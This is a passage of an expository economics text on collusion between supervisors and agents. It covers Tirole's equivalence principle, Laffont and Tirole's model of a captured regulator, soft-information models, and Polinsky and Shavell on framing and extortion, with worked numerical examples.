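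The same rewriting works for any side deal, so for every contract that leads to bribery there is a collusion-proof one that leaves everyone equally well off. Because of this *equivalence principle*, the principal can look for the best contract among collusion-proof ones alone. If the agent's favours lose value on the way to the supervisor, the principal can gain from the rewriting, because an official payment avoids that loss.

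The rewriting only works if the official contract can do everything the side deal does, and it can't always. In a 1996 model by Kofman and Lawarrée, some auditors are honest and others are not, and the principal can't tell them apart. Açıkgöz (2018), in *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard*, explains that a reward large enough to stop the dishonest auditors from taking bribes also goes to the honest ones, who would have told the truth without it. Letting the dishonest auditors take bribes can therefore be cheaper. Even then, auditors are worth hiring, because a manager who performed badly still has to pay for a good report.

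Supervisors also make mistakes. *Supervisory Efficiency, Collusion, and Contract Design* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2018) examines a supervisor that may misjudge how hard two agents worked and whose reports nobody can check. Agents want extra pay for the risk of a wrong report. Under some conditions the principal gains by tolerating collusion, because the side deals help correct the errors. An agent that worked hard but received a bad mark by mistake might pay to have it changed. Neither model undermines Tirole's result for a supervisor of known character with hard and accurate evidence, but real supervisors often don't fit that description.

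If the principle does hold, the amount of bribery that comes to light is a poor measure of how much collusion matters. A principal that follows Tirole's advice sees no bribes, but the threat of them still makes it pay the supervisor a bonus and pay the agent more in state 4. The threat may also make it stop asking for reports it could not trust. Tirole wrote that the collusion people observe understates its real effect because organisations design their incentives to prevent it. He noted that organisations rarely ask foremen to assess how much their workers contribute.

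A low number of bribery cases could mean that the contract prevents collusion or that nobody is tempted to collude. To tell which, one would have to look for costly precautions that make sense only if collusion is a threat. The Gujarat audits fit neither explanation, because the data clearly showed misreporting. The board evidently did not have a collusion-proof contract, either because nobody had designed one or because nobody with the power to introduce one wanted to.

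### From owner to advocate

The principal's loss depends mainly on the supervisor's attitude to risk. A supervisor that cares only about its average payoff can buy the enterprise for a fixed fee, like the auditor who bought the grant scheme, and then gains nothing by hiding evidence. The principal loses nothing in this case, provided that everyone can observe the profit, it takes the form of money, and it captures everything the principal cares about. Tirole linked this case to Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's idea of a monitor that owns whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. A regulator cannot buy the public interest this way, because nobody can total its value and pay it to the regulator as profit.

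An infinitely risk-averse supervisor is the opposite extreme, and judges a contract only by its lowest wage. A bonus in state 4 doesn't make the job more attractive to this supervisor, so the principal cannot recover the money by paying it less in other states. The principal does better to give the 40 to the agent, which takes the money into account when deciding whether to accept the contract. The agent then gains the same in states 3 and 4, and the supervisor's evidence of high productivity no longer affects anything.

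Evidence of low productivity is still useful because it lets the principal ask for the efficient 200 units of effort instead of 160. The agent also wants the supervisor to produce it. A supervisor of this kind therefore reports only what helps the agent and becomes the agent's advocate. The principal can still learn from an advocate that cannot forge evidence, much as an employer can learn from a doctor's certificate even though the patient asked for it. Tirole's examples of a teacher who defends a class before the head of the school and a colonel who covers for a regiment come close to this case.

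Tirole's working paper contains a more pessimistic example, in which the supervisor is worth nothing to the owner. A production engineer samples the pieces a worker has made and counts the faulty ones. The owner sees only that the pieces have arrived, and the engineer can always report fewer faults than there are. If the owner pays less when the engineer reports more faults, the engineer will report as few as possible and share the money with the worker, who then has no reason to take care. Offering more money does not help, so the owner is better off without an engineer.

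This result is so much worse because all the engineer's evidence counts against the worker, and because the owner has no profit figure to compare with the report. Even a rough independent sign of quality, such as the number of customer complaints, would improve it. The owner could tie the engineer's pay to that number, which would give the engineer a reason to put pressure on the worker.

### Rules in place of discretion

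If information from supervisors is expensive or unreliable, an organisation should rely on it less. Tirole thought this explained why so many organisations are run by impersonal rules. A foreman may know that a worker has a good reason to be absent and still have no authority to allow it. If the foreman could decide, the worker could offer a bribe for permission. A rule that applies to everyone makes no use of what the foreman knows, but the owner can easily check whether the foreman followed it. The drawback is that a clerk may have to apply a rule even when they know it makes no sense in a particular case.

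He explained the weakness of many reward schemes in a similar way. Supervisors often have only a fixed amount to distribute, such as one promotion among five workers, or grades that count only relative to the class average. Because the total is fixed, a supervisor cannot collude with the whole group by being generous to everyone at the principal's expense, but can still collude with one worker by favouring them over the others.

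The principal can also reduce what the agent has to gain from a deal with the supervisor. In the invented figures, if the principal asks for 140 units of effort in state 2 instead of 160, a high-productivity agent's gain from passing for an unlucky one falls from 60 to 48, so the supervisor's silence is worth less to the agent. The change also reduces profit in state 2 by 20 and the cost of effort by 15, a net loss of 5 whenever that state occurs.

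Tirole offered the prevalence of rules and weak rewards as indirect evidence for his theory, though he admitted relying on casual observation. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both have other explanations. Rewards could also be weak because workers dislike risk. Tirole himself noted that rules protect workers from a foreman who might fire them out of personal dislike or blackmail them with the threat of dismissal. A sharper test would check whether, for the same kind of work, rules are stricter where supervisors and workers have more opportunity to make deals, but he did not attempt one.

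He also expected principals to bypass the supervisor by doing more of the monitoring themselves or sending in outsiders. Strausz's *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (1997) gives a reason to limit this. Strausz found that a principal does better to hire a supervisor than to monitor the agent itself when both have the same monitoring technology, even if the supervisor can collude with the agent. As Açıkgöz explains, an agent expects a principal that monitors alone to keep quiet about good work to avoid paying for it, but the principal can pay a supervisor to reveal it.

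### Paying the supervisor not to look

In Tirole's model, supervision costs nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel added a cost and allowed for collusive deals made before the inspection as well as after it.

With the same figures, a contract that prevents the later deal may not prevent the earlier one. Suppose the supervisor earns 80 in state 4 and 40 in the others, and finds the truth half the time when it looks. Before anyone knows the agent's productivity, and leaving risk aside, the agent expects to gain 65 on average if the supervisor looks and 70 if it does not. The supervisor expects wages of 50 if it looks and 40 if it does not. If looking takes effort that the supervisor values at 8, it is still 2 better off looking, so it will look if there is no side deal. But the agent would pay up to 5 to avoid the inspection, and the supervisor would accept anything above 2. They could agree on 3, for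 example, and the supervisor would not look.

If inspecting costs the supervisor only 4, the deal fails, because the supervisor would want at least 6 and the agent would still pay no more than 5. A more reliable inspection also makes the deal less attractive, because the pair gives up more evidence of low productivity, which the agent would want the principal to see. This explains the finding that the principal can ignore earlier deals when supervision costs little and is likely to produce evidence.

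When supervision is costly or often fails, the remedy is to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for evidence and its pay for an empty report. If inspecting costs 8, an extra 6 for evidence of either kind is just enough. An inspection finds evidence half the time, so the supervisor expects 3 more from inspecting, which cancels the 3 that the supervisor and agent would together gain by skipping it. The principal then needs no separate incentive to keep the supervisor from being lazy. The agent loses from being inspected, so if the pair does not gain by skipping the inspection, the supervisor alone must lose by skipping it.

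In an earlier version of the paper, Bac and Kucuksenel reported that the principal can ignore one kind of collusion or the other, depending on the numbers in the model. But Açıkgöz, in a master's thesis that Bac supervised, found that when the agent's effort is hidden, preventing deals made after the inspection does not automatically prevent those made before it, or the reverse. Preventing both could double the principal's expected wage bill, but it was never worse for the principal than allowing some of the later deals. Açıkgöz did not consider allowing the earlier deals, because a supervisor that has agreed not to look gives the agent no reason to work.

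## Laffont and Tirole's model of a captured regulator

In Tirole's 1986 model, the principal can defend against a bribe in two ways, by paying the supervisor a bonus for disclosure or by leaving the agent less rent to protect. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole worked out how a legislature should combine the two when the agent is a monopoly and the supervisor is its regulator. They circulated this analysis as a working paper, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, in 1988 and published it in 1991.

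### A firm, an agency and Congress

The principal is Congress, the supervisor is a regulatory agency, and the agent is a firm without competitors. The firm produces *q* units at a cost of

*C* = (β − *e*)*q*

where β reflects its technology and *e* is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. That effort costs the managers ψ(*e*), and each further unit of it costs them more than the last. With probability ν the firm is efficient and β is low. Otherwise β is higher by Δβ. Congress sees the output and the cost but neither β nor *e*, so it cannot tell a good plant run lazily from a poor plant run hard. It covers the firm's cost, keeps the revenue and pays the firm a fee on top. The firm's rent is the fee minus ψ(*e*), and the firm refuses any contract that would make this negative.

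The agency finds hard proof of β with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. To give the agency a favour worth 1, the firm has to spend 1 + λ_f. If λ_f is 1, half of what the firm spends is lost. In the example of the job for the auditor's nephew, where 40 percent is lost, λ_f is about 0.67.

Congress wants the largest total gain for consumers, the firm and the agency. Money that goes to the firm is therefore no loss in itself, but Congress has to raise it through taxes, which discourage useful work and trade. Each dollar raised costs society 1 + λ dollars, so each dollar of rent has a net cost of λ dollars. Laffont and Tirole put λ at about 0.3 for the United States. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, cite a later estimate by Laffont of roughly 0.3 for developed countries and well above 1 for poorer ones.

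In Tirole's earlier model, the principal could recover most of the supervisor's bonus by paying it less when it had nothing to disclose. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency already knows what it has found when Congress offers the contract, and it will not work for less than its minimum salary in any state. Congress therefore bears the whole bonus, even though this agency does not mind risk. Armstrong and Sappington point out that this result depends heavily on the minimum salary. If Congress could fine the agency for reporting nothing, and the agency cared only about its average pay, Congress could get the information for free.

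### What silence is worth

An inefficient firm that makes an effort of *e* needs a fee of ψ(*e*) to take part. An efficient firm can reach the same cost with an effort of only *e* − Δβ and collect the same fee. Its rent is

Φ(*e*) = ψ(*e*) − ψ(*e* − Δβ).

This rent grows with *e* because each additional unit of effort burdens the firm more than the last. The more effort Congress demands from an inefficient firm, the more an efficient firm gains by pretending to be inefficient.

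In one example, the firm always produces one unit, effort costs *e*²/2, β is equally likely to be 2 or 2.5, and λ is 0.3. The best effort is 1, because up to that point extra effort saves more than it costs. If Congress knew only the probabilities and asked every firm for that effort, an efficient firm would keep a rent of 0.375. Congress does better to ask an inefficient firm for an effort of 0.885. That firm then produces at a cost of 1.615 and receives a fee of 0.391. An efficient firm can match that cost with an effort of 0.385, which costs it 0.074, so its rent falls to 0.317.

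If the agency can prove that the firm is efficient, Congress can take away the whole rent. The firm's stake in the agency's silence is therefore Φ(*e*). Let *s*₁ be the agency's pay for disclosing the proof and *s*₀ its pay for reporting nothing. The firm will not bribe the agency if

(1 + λ_f)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ Φ(*e*).

The left side is what the firm would have to spend to make up for the agency's lost bonus. Congress has no reason to pay more than it must, so it sets the bonus at Φ(*e*)/(1 + λ_f). Congress doesn't need to pay a bonus for proof that the firm is inefficient, because such a firm earns no rent whatever the agency reports.

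Congress can also make the bonus smaller by asking an inefficient firm for less effort when the agency reports nothing. Lowering that effort slightly wastes (1 + λ)(1 − *e*) per unit, and it does so with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − ν). It saves λΔβ per unit in rent when the firm is efficient and the agency has found nothing, and λΔβ/(1 + λ_f) in bonus when the agency has proof. Setting the expected waste equal to the expected savings gives

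*e* = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)] · [ν/(1 − ν)] · Δβ · [1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))/(1 + λ_f)].

Without the threat of bribery, the last bracket is 1. The table gives the results for an agency that finds proof half the time. The last column is the expected loss to society compared with the case where Congress knows β.

| | Effort of an inefficient firm when the agency reports nothing | Rent of an efficient firm in the same case | Agency's bonus | Expected loss |
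|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress knows β | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No bribery possible | 0.885 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.026 |
| λ_f = 1 | 0.827 | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.037 |
| λ_f = 0 | 0.769 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.048 |

Congress does not change the other contracts. An efficient firm still makes an effort of 1, and so does an inefficient firm when the agency has proved that it is inefficient.

In this example, an inefficient firm would choose an effort of 0.769 if it could keep about 77 percent of its savings, and 0.885 if it could keep about 88 percent. This is what Laffont and Tirole mean by saying that the threat of capture leads to low-powered incentives. They expect it to move contracts only somewhat closer to cost-plus, under which the firm recovers its costs and keeps none of its savings.

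Most of the protection here comes from the bonus. If λ_f is 0 and Congress pays the bonus but still asks for an effort of 0.885, the expected loss would be 0.050 instead of 0.048, so the weaker incentives save only about 9 percent of what the threat of bribery would otherwise cost. Weaker incentives matter more where public money is expensive. With λ at 1, Congress would lower the effort from 0.75 to 0.5 and save a quarter of that cost.

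Without an agency the expected loss would be 0.052, so an incorruptible one is worth 0.026, not counting its basic salary. The threat of bribery destroys 44 percent of that value when λ_f is 1 and 83 percent when it is 0. When λ_f is 0, Congress has to pay the agency exactly as much as it would otherwise leave to the firm, so proof that the firm is efficient saves it nothing. The agency is then useful only for proving that a firm is inefficient, which lets Congress ask that firm for the full effort. Armstrong and Sappington analyse a regulator that can prove only low costs. They find that if society values a gain to the regulator as much as a gain to the firm, this regulator is worth using only when favours lose some value in passing from the firm to the regulator.

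A better-informed agency makes the distortion larger. With λ_f at 1, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the effort Congress asks for from 0.827 to 0.654, because Congress has to pay the bonus more often. But the weak incentives also apply less often, because the agency is less likely to report that it found nothing.

### Making favours expensive

Policy partly determines the transfer cost, λ_f. In the example, raising λ_f from 0 to 1 reduces the expected loss by about 0.010, and raising it from 1 to 3 reduces the loss by roughly another 0.006. Armstrong and Sappington suggest that, for outright bribery, λ_f can be read as the penalty for bribing an official multiplied by the chance of a conviction. In a 1989 companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making: Regulatory Institutions*, Laffont and Tirole mention that λ_f may also be high because officials are public-minded, or because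 they change jobs often and have little time to build up trust with the firm.

Raising the transfer cost has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Laffont and Tirole note that restricting officials' later employment is expensive because people who know how to run an industry are scarce. They also quote the political scientist Kenneth Warren's view that conflict-of-interest laws are almost impossible to enforce except against flagrant violations. If he is right, such laws would mostly stop the favours that are already easiest to detect.

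### A firm hurt by its own power to bribe

The efficient firm's rent falls from 0.317 to 0.260 as bribery becomes easier. Congress expects the bribe and pays the agency enough to refuse it, so the firm gains nothing when the agency has proof against it. When the agency has no proof, the firm earns less than it would under an incorruptible agency. If Congress instead paid the agency the same salary whatever it reported, the firm would keep 0.317, minus the bribe, even when the agency had proof.

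An efficient firm should therefore welcome a law against bribing regulators if Congress believes the law will work and strengthens the firm's incentives in response. If regulated firms generally lobby against such laws, they may dislike the paperwork, or they may know that their legislature does not respond to capture as the model assumes.

Congress's response to the threat of capture can look like capture. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an inefficient firm that makes less effort has higher costs, so Congress lets it charge a higher price. In Armstrong and Sappington's version, the firm cannot reduce its costs, and Congress directly cuts the low-cost firm's stake in capture by raising the high-cost firm's price. The higher price lowers the high-cost firm's sales, which reduces the rent a low-cost firm can earn by imitating it. An outsider who saw high prices and generous cost reimbursement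 might conclude that the firm had bought its regulator, even though Congress had adopted them to keep the regulator honest.

### Who has something to buy

In this model, a group has power if Congress has to change the regulation because the group can organise. The only favour the agency can sell is withholding information from Congress, so a group has power only if it gains from Congress being uninformed.

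Laffont and Tirole show this by letting output vary and adding a group of environmentalists who live near the plant and want the firm to produce less. This group neither buys the product nor pays the taxes that support it. When the agency can prove that the firm is inefficient, the firm does not care whether Congress finds out, but the environmentalists would pay the agency to hide the proof. If Congress remains uninformed, it asks the firm for less effort, so costs and price stay higher and the firm sells less.

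Consumers of the product want the opposite. An efficient firm produces the same amount whatever the agency reports, but if the firm is inefficient, hiding the proof would raise the price. Consumers would therefore never pay the agency for silence. They also have no need to pay for disclosure, which Congress already rewards, so organising them would not change the regulation.

The same environmentalists would also lose their power if the firm's output were fixed and the uncertain cost were the cost of installing cleanup equipment. An informed Congress can demand more cleaning, so the environmentalists would want the agency to disclose what it knows. Laffont and Tirole make a similar comparison between rich and poor. If the rich pay for benefits to poor households, and good information allows more benefits to be provided, then the rich, but not the poor, can gain from the agency's silence.

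This differs from Stigler's market, where regulation goes to the group that offers the most after paying to organise itself. In the earlier example, the 10 million consumers had twice as much at stake as the 10 firms, so they could outbid the firms if organising cost nothing. In Laffont and Tirole's model, consumers would have nothing to bid for, even if they were rich and united.

Power also has a different meaning in the two theories, so they conflict less than they seem to. Stigler's unorganised consumers lose money because they have no power. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress already looks after consumers, and the firm is worse off because it has power. Laffont and Tirole's conclusion also depends on the agency being able to hide evidence but not invent it. If the agency could forge proof that a firm was efficient, consumers might pay for the forgery to get more output, and willingness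 to pay would matter again.

The published 1991 article states the contrast with Stigler less sharply than the 1988 paper, at least in its abstract. The 1988 abstract rejects the idea that supply and demand determine the power of interest groups, and adds that the damage from several groups may compound instead of cancelling out. The 1991 abstract omits both statements but keeps the narrower finding that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, along with the results on smaller stakes and low-powered incentives.

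### When two pressures add up

The polluting firm and the environmentalists both want Congress to remain uninformed, the firm to protect its rent and the environmentalists to keep output down. The 1988 paper calls them "objective accomplices". In Becker's theory, by contrast, the two sides oppose each other, and the losers' resistance limits what the winners can take.

Congress now has to reward the agency for proof of inefficiency as well. If the environmentalists must spend 1 + λ_e to give the agency 1, the bonus has to be at least

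[*D*(output with disclosure) − *D*(output without disclosure)] / (1 + λ_e)

where *D* is the damage that pollution does to them. Congress can reduce this bonus by bringing the two output levels closer together. It lowers an inefficient firm's output when the agency has proof, and raises it when the agency reports nothing.

Through the second change, better-organised environmentalists make an efficient firm richer. When an inefficient firm has more units to produce, each cut in unit cost saves more, so Congress asks it for more effort, and the rent from imitating it grows. In the numerical example with λ_f at 1, if Congress raises the inefficient firm's output from 1 to 1.04, its effort rises from 0.827 to 0.867 and the efficient firm's rent rises from 0.288 to 0.308. Environmentalists also benefit when the firm finds it easier to bribe the agency, because Congress responds with weaker incentives,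 which lead to lower output and less pollution.

This assumes that Congress needs the firm's product. If it doesn't, it may offer only a contract that an inefficient firm would refuse. An efficient firm then can't gain by pretending to be inefficient, so it earns no rent and bribery has no purpose. But society gets nothing if the firm turns out to be inefficient. In the original example with a fixed output of 1, and with no bribery possible, Congress would take this risk if an inefficient firm's production were worth less than 0.052 to society, net of all costs. With λ_f at 0, the threshold is 0.095. Stronger interest groups make closure more attractive, so environmentalists, who would enrich the firm if Congress needed its product, may instead cause it to shut down.

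### A Congress that wants to know

Congress in this model wants honest information and is willing to pay for it. Laffont and Tirole call this an oversimplification, because interest groups influence legislators too, but they defend it in three ways. First, they see it as a step toward a more general theory. Second, they suggest reading "the agency" as the regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" as the rest of the legislature. Third, they argue that the method also works for a principal with other aims, as long as that principal wants to control the outcome.

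The third defence is the most useful because it doesn't require Congress to be virtuous, though Congress must lose something when the firm earns a rent. A legislator whose campaign the firm funds may share in the rent, and then has no reason to reward an agency for exposing it. Laffont and Tirole include influence through key elected officials among the ways an industry can win over an agency.

In the companion paper, they also objected that a benevolent legislature would never gain from limiting its own powers or those of an equally benevolent agency, yet real regulators work under many such limits. For example, American agencies that regulated electricity and telecommunications could not pay the firms they supervised. Laffont and Tirole explained such limits by assuming that those who write the rules do not trust those who will apply them.

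Suppose the agency knows the firm's fixed cost and can overstate it as a favour to the firm. If the agency may pay the firm out of taxes, the overstatement doesn't affect the price, so consumers have no reason to investigate and the agency always colludes. If the firm must cover all its costs from sales, the overstatement raises the price. Consumers, or journalists writing for them, then have a reason to look for evidence and take it to court. But because the price includes the fixed cost, some people go without a product they value at more than it would cost to supply them.

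In this version, banning payments becomes more attractive when consumers can investigate cheaply and when favours are worth much less to the agency than they cost the giver. Allowing payments is better when there is little uncertainty about the firm's cost. Sometimes leaving the monopoly unregulated is better than either rule, because a regulator can abuse a vague mandate.

This answers part of the objection, but it assumes instead that the people who write the constitution are benevolent, and it relies on watchdogs that the firm has not bought. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that consumer groups, auditors and congressional committees may collude as well. They suggest that consumers may be better placed than the others because their reward is a lower price, so they gain more when they uncover a larger abuse. For a paid auditor, someone would have to decide in advance how much more to pay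 for uncovering a rigged electricity price than an overpriced box of pencils.

### Not knowing the price of a favour

Congress has to know λ_f to set the bonus. Suppose it believes that λ_f is 1, offers the agency 0.144 and leaves the firm a stake of 0.288. If λ_f is actually 0.5, the firm can deliver favours worth 0.192, and the agency will hide its proof every time. If Congress instead underestimates λ_f, it pays too much but still gets the information. A cautious Congress would therefore probably pay as if bribery were somewhat easier than it believed.

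A single figure also covers very different kinds of favour. Laffont and Tirole include in it the risk of punishment, officials' preference for cash over entertainment, their discomfort at betraying a public duty, and the cost of organising a group. They report that most of their results still hold if the value reaching the agency depends on the stake in a more complicated way, for instance because each member of a group adds a fixed cost of collecting money. But a bribe today and a job in five years may differ in ways that this figure doesn't capture. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, distinguish the two in a model that runs over time, whereas economists often treat them as substitutes.

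### When nobody can prove anything

Laffont and Tirole relaxed the assumption of hard evidence in a variant without an agency. A monopoly serves two groups of customers, one of which is slightly cheaper to serve, and only the firm and its customers know which. Congress would like to charge the cheaper group less but must rely on the firm to identify it, so the group that costs more to serve may bribe the firm to report that it is the cheaper one.

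Suppose each group buys about 50 units, and serving the expensive group costs 2 more per unit. If the prices differ by 1, a group gains about 50 by getting the lower price. If the favoured group buys one unit more than the other, the lie costs the firm only about 2, because it supplies one extra unit to the expensive group and one fewer to the cheap group. Reducing the price difference to 0.1 lowers the gain to about 5 and the cost of lying to about 0.2, so the bribe is still profitable. Because this is true at any price difference, Congress should charge both groups the same. A single price leaves neither group anything to gain from a bribe, but it ignores a real difference in cost. Congress can set separate prices only if the cost difference is large enough to make lying expensive for the firm.

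If the cheap group can organise too, it may pay the firm to tell the truth. Congress can then do best by allowing the payment, if raising money this way costs little more than raising it through taxes. When the difference in cost is small, a single price is still better. Tirole's equivalence principle fails here because the customers know whether the firm has told the truth and can make their payment depend on it, while Congress cannot.

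## Forged evidence, extortion and siding against the weaker party

In Laffont and Tirole's example with two groups of customers, Congress settles for a single price because it cannot check what the firm tells it. A principal that hires a supervisor can likewise be unable to check what the supervisor reports. The models so far have mostly assumed that a supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it. A supervisor who can invent evidence can help the agent with a false proof or threaten the agent with a false charge.

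### A report nobody can check

Preventing collusion in Tirole's four states depends heavily on hard evidence. In the invented figures, the wages that prevented collusion gave the supervisor 80 for proving high productivity and 40 in the other states. Suppose the supervisor can now claim to have proof of anything. An agent with high productivity can put in 80 units of effort, produce a profit of 300 and have the supervisor certify that its productivity is low. The principal then pays the agent 160 and the supervisor 40. The agent's effort costs it 16, so the two together gain 184, compared with 140 if they tell the truth. The principal keeps 100 instead of 180.

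To prevent this, the principal must make the pair's total pay depend only on profit. If one report earned the pair more than another at the same profit, the supervisor would always send that one. The principal then learns nothing from the report. Cont, in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, quotes Tirole's conclusion that soft information becomes useless once the supervisor and the agent collude.

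The argument assumes that the supervisor and the agent can redivide the money without loss. Baliga showed that a supervisor with soft information can still be useful if side deals involve some friction. In Cont's model, the supervisor can also make mistakes, and soft information is useful only if favours lose some value on the way to the supervisor and the supervisor is not wrong too often. Cont also considered evidence that the supervisor can forge only with the agent's help. He found it worth no more to the principal than soft information, which makes sense for collusion, since the agent is happy to help with the forgery.

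### What the two don't know about each other

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, found a source of friction that does not depend on favours losing value. In their model, only the agent knows whether its costs are low or high. The supervisor has an indication of these costs, which the agent also sees, and offers the agent a side contract before learning the actual costs. The supervisor therefore has the same problem as the principal, because a low-cost agent will not admit to low costs without getting something in return.

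Suppose a low-cost agent makes each unit for 7 and a high-cost agent for 10. The two types are equally likely, and the supervisor's signal is right three times out of four. The principal pays a high-cost agent just its costs, so a low-cost agent that pretends to be one gains 3 on every unit. The principal must match that gain to get a low-cost agent to tell the truth, which makes large orders from a high-cost agent expensive, especially when low costs are likely. Say the principal orders 20 units from a high-cost agent if the supervisor reports "probably low" and 28 if the report is "probably high". A truthful low-cost agent must then earn a profit of 60 after the first report and 84 after the second.

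When the indication is "probably low", a low-cost agent would pay up to 24 for the opposite report. The principal can match this by paying the supervisor 24 if it reports "probably low" and the agent then admits to low costs. The principal can recover the money by charging the supervisor 72 if the agent turns out to have high costs after that report. Low costs are three times as likely as high costs in this case, so the bonus and the charge cancel out on average.

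The charge gives the supervisor a new reason to switch its report to "probably high" whenever the agent has high costs. But the supervisor has to settle the side contract before it knows those costs. If the contract lets a high-cost agent make 28 units instead of 20, a low-cost agent can earn 84 by pretending to have high costs, so the supervisor must pay it 24 more to be honest. On average, the supervisor saves 18 in charges and pays out an extra 18. It gains nothing by lying, and the principal pays nothing extra for a report that nobody can check.

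If the supervisor knew the agent's costs, it could change the report only for high-cost agents and save the full 72 each time. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the principal would then order the same quantity whatever the supervisor reported, as Tirole's conclusion implies.

Few supervisors would happily accept a charge three times the size of their bonus. A cautious one wants extra pay for the risk, so the principal brings the two order quantities closer together, which reduces both the bonus and the charge. The more cautious the supervisor, the less its report affects the order, and in the extreme case the principal ignores the report. The scheme would also fail with an official the principal cannot charge.

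More accurate information can also make a cautious supervisor less useful. In the example, an indication that was right 95 percent of the time would require a charge 19 times the bonus. A supervisor that is always right has nothing left to learn about the agent, so the two bargain as if they were a single party. The principal then does no better than with a supervisor that guesses, so the best accuracy lies in between. But in Cont's model, where deals are harder to make because favours lose value, soft reports are as good as hard evidence if the supervisor is never mistaken. Whether a principal should want its supervisor to know the agent very well therefore depends on what it expects to hinder a deal between them.

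von Negenborn and Pollrich suggest that the principal can create this kind of ignorance on purpose. It could, for instance, set the supervisor's bonus at random and not tell the agent how large it is. An agent offering a bribe would then risk overpaying, because the supervisors most eager to accept are those with the smallest bonuses. They compare the result to a used-car market that breaks down because buyers suspect whatever is for sale.

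### Letting the supervisor hire the agent

So far the principal has had a contract with both the supervisor and the agent. The principal could instead pay only the supervisor and let the supervisor hire the agent, as a homeowner lets a builder hire the subcontractors. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that in their setting this arrangement works just as well.

The two arrangements differ in what an agent gets if it refuses the supervisor's deal. Under delegation, it gets nothing. Under the other arrangement, it can fall back on its own contract with the principal, and the principal could make that fallback more generous. But a more generous fallback would help the two collude, because the supervisor would have less to gain from haggling over the agent's rent and they would find it easier to agree on a lie. The principal therefore wants the fallback to be as low as possible, as the supervisor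 would too.

One advantage of delegation over a direct contract is that it avoids a problem that arises when the agent has a fallback. The supervisor may infer the agent's costs from a refusal, which can lead to outcomes the principal did not intend. But a direct contract does better when side deals are hard to enforce, or when the supervisor is likely enough to be honest.

Delegating to a supervisor can also leave the principal worse off than having no supervisor. *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision* (Celik, 2009) shows this for a supervisor with a different kind of partial knowledge, one that can narrow down the agent's costs, for example by ruling out the highest of three levels. The result relies on a standard assumption about how likely the different levels are. If the principal contracts with both parties instead, it can do better than with no supervisor. Delegation probably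 does worse because the supervisor profits from what it knows while the agent still profits from what the supervisor doesn't know, so the principal pays twice. Since a well-designed direct contract can reproduce anything that delegation achieves, a principal that is unsure what its supervisor knows should probably keep a contract with the agent.

### When the bonus pays for a false charge

In all these deals the agent gains from the lie, but a supervisor who can invent evidence without help can also use it against the agent. Polinsky and Shavell (*Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, 2001) call a false report against an innocent person *framing*.

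In the numerical example, the fine is 10,000 dollars, and an inspector gets 70 percent of whatever a deal is worth. Inspectors catch 11 percent of offenders and can frame 3.3 percent of innocent people. The table adds a bonus for each violation an inspector reports. The last column shows how much more a person can expect to lose by breaking the rule than by keeping it, which would be 1,100 dollars with honest inspectors.

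| Bonus per reported violation | What a caught offender pays | What the inspector earns from a false report | What a targeted innocent person pays | Expected extra cost of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 (bribe) | 0 | 0 | 770 |
| 4,000 | 8,200 (bribe) | 4,000 | 8,200 (extortion) | 631 |
| 12,000 | 10,000 (fine) | 12,000 | 10,000 (fine) | 770 |

With a bonus of 4,000 for reporting someone, the inspector will not take less than 4,000 to stay silent, and the person facing the report will not pay more than the fine of 10,000. They settle on 4,000 plus 70 percent of the 6,000 difference, or 8,200. An innocent person pays the same bribe as a guilty one because the fine would be the same. With a bonus of 12,000, nobody would pay the inspector enough to stay silent, so bribery ends, but the inspector now reports innocent people too.

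The small bonus raises the price of bribes but weakens deterrence. An offender can expect to lose 902 dollars and an innocent person 271, so obeying the rule saves only 631. The large bonus brings the saving back to 770, but innocent people now pay fines.

The first row assumes that nobody believes the threat when the inspector earns nothing by carrying it out. Polinsky and Shavell assume that people do believe it. Under their assumption, innocent people pay 7,000 even without a bonus, and the extra cost of breaking the rule is 539. Either bonus in the table raises that extra cost. The case for a bonus therefore depends partly on how much extortion inspectors can already get away with, and on whether the bonus makes them look for more people to frame. If the large bonus raised the share of innocent people at risk from 3.3 percent to more than about 5.6 percent, the extra cost of breaking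 the rule would fall below 539.

Polinsky and Shavell recommend the heaviest possible penalties for bribery and framing, but none for extortion. If a penalty for extortion fails to stop the inspector, the victim has to pay and may also be fined for paying. If it does stop the extortion, the inspector may frame the victim instead, which they consider worse for society. They acknowledge that punishing extortion may be right under other assumptions.

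### Hiding the evidence that clears someone

Even if inventing a violation is difficult, a supervisor might threaten to hide evidence in the agent's favour. In Tirole's numerical example, an unlucky agent gains 20 if the supervisor proves that its productivity is low, so the supervisor could demand up to 20 for the proof. Laffont and Tirole considered this threat not credible unless the supervisor has a reputation to keep. The supervisor earns no more for reporting nothing than for showing the proof, so an agent that refuses to pay can expect the supervisor to show it anyway. But a supervisor that deals with many agents might hide one agent's evidence, at no profit, to make the next agent pay.

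Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) show in *Bribery vs. extortion*, the draft of their later article, how the threat can become credible without reputation. They assume that the supervisor can hide evidence alone but needs the agent's help to forge it. For example, a police officer and a drunk driver can easily swap a blood sample if they cooperate.

Suppose an agent's work turns out badly, which can happen even if it worked hard. The principal pays the agent 100 if the supervisor proves the agent worked hard and 60 if the supervisor finds nothing. When the supervisor has found nothing, the supervisor and agent can forge a proof and share the extra 40. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor 40 more for reporting nothing than for proof of hard work. But a supervisor with genuine proof now gains 40 by hiding it, so it can demand 40 from an agent that worked hard. The agent ends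 up with 60 whether or not the supervisor saw it working.

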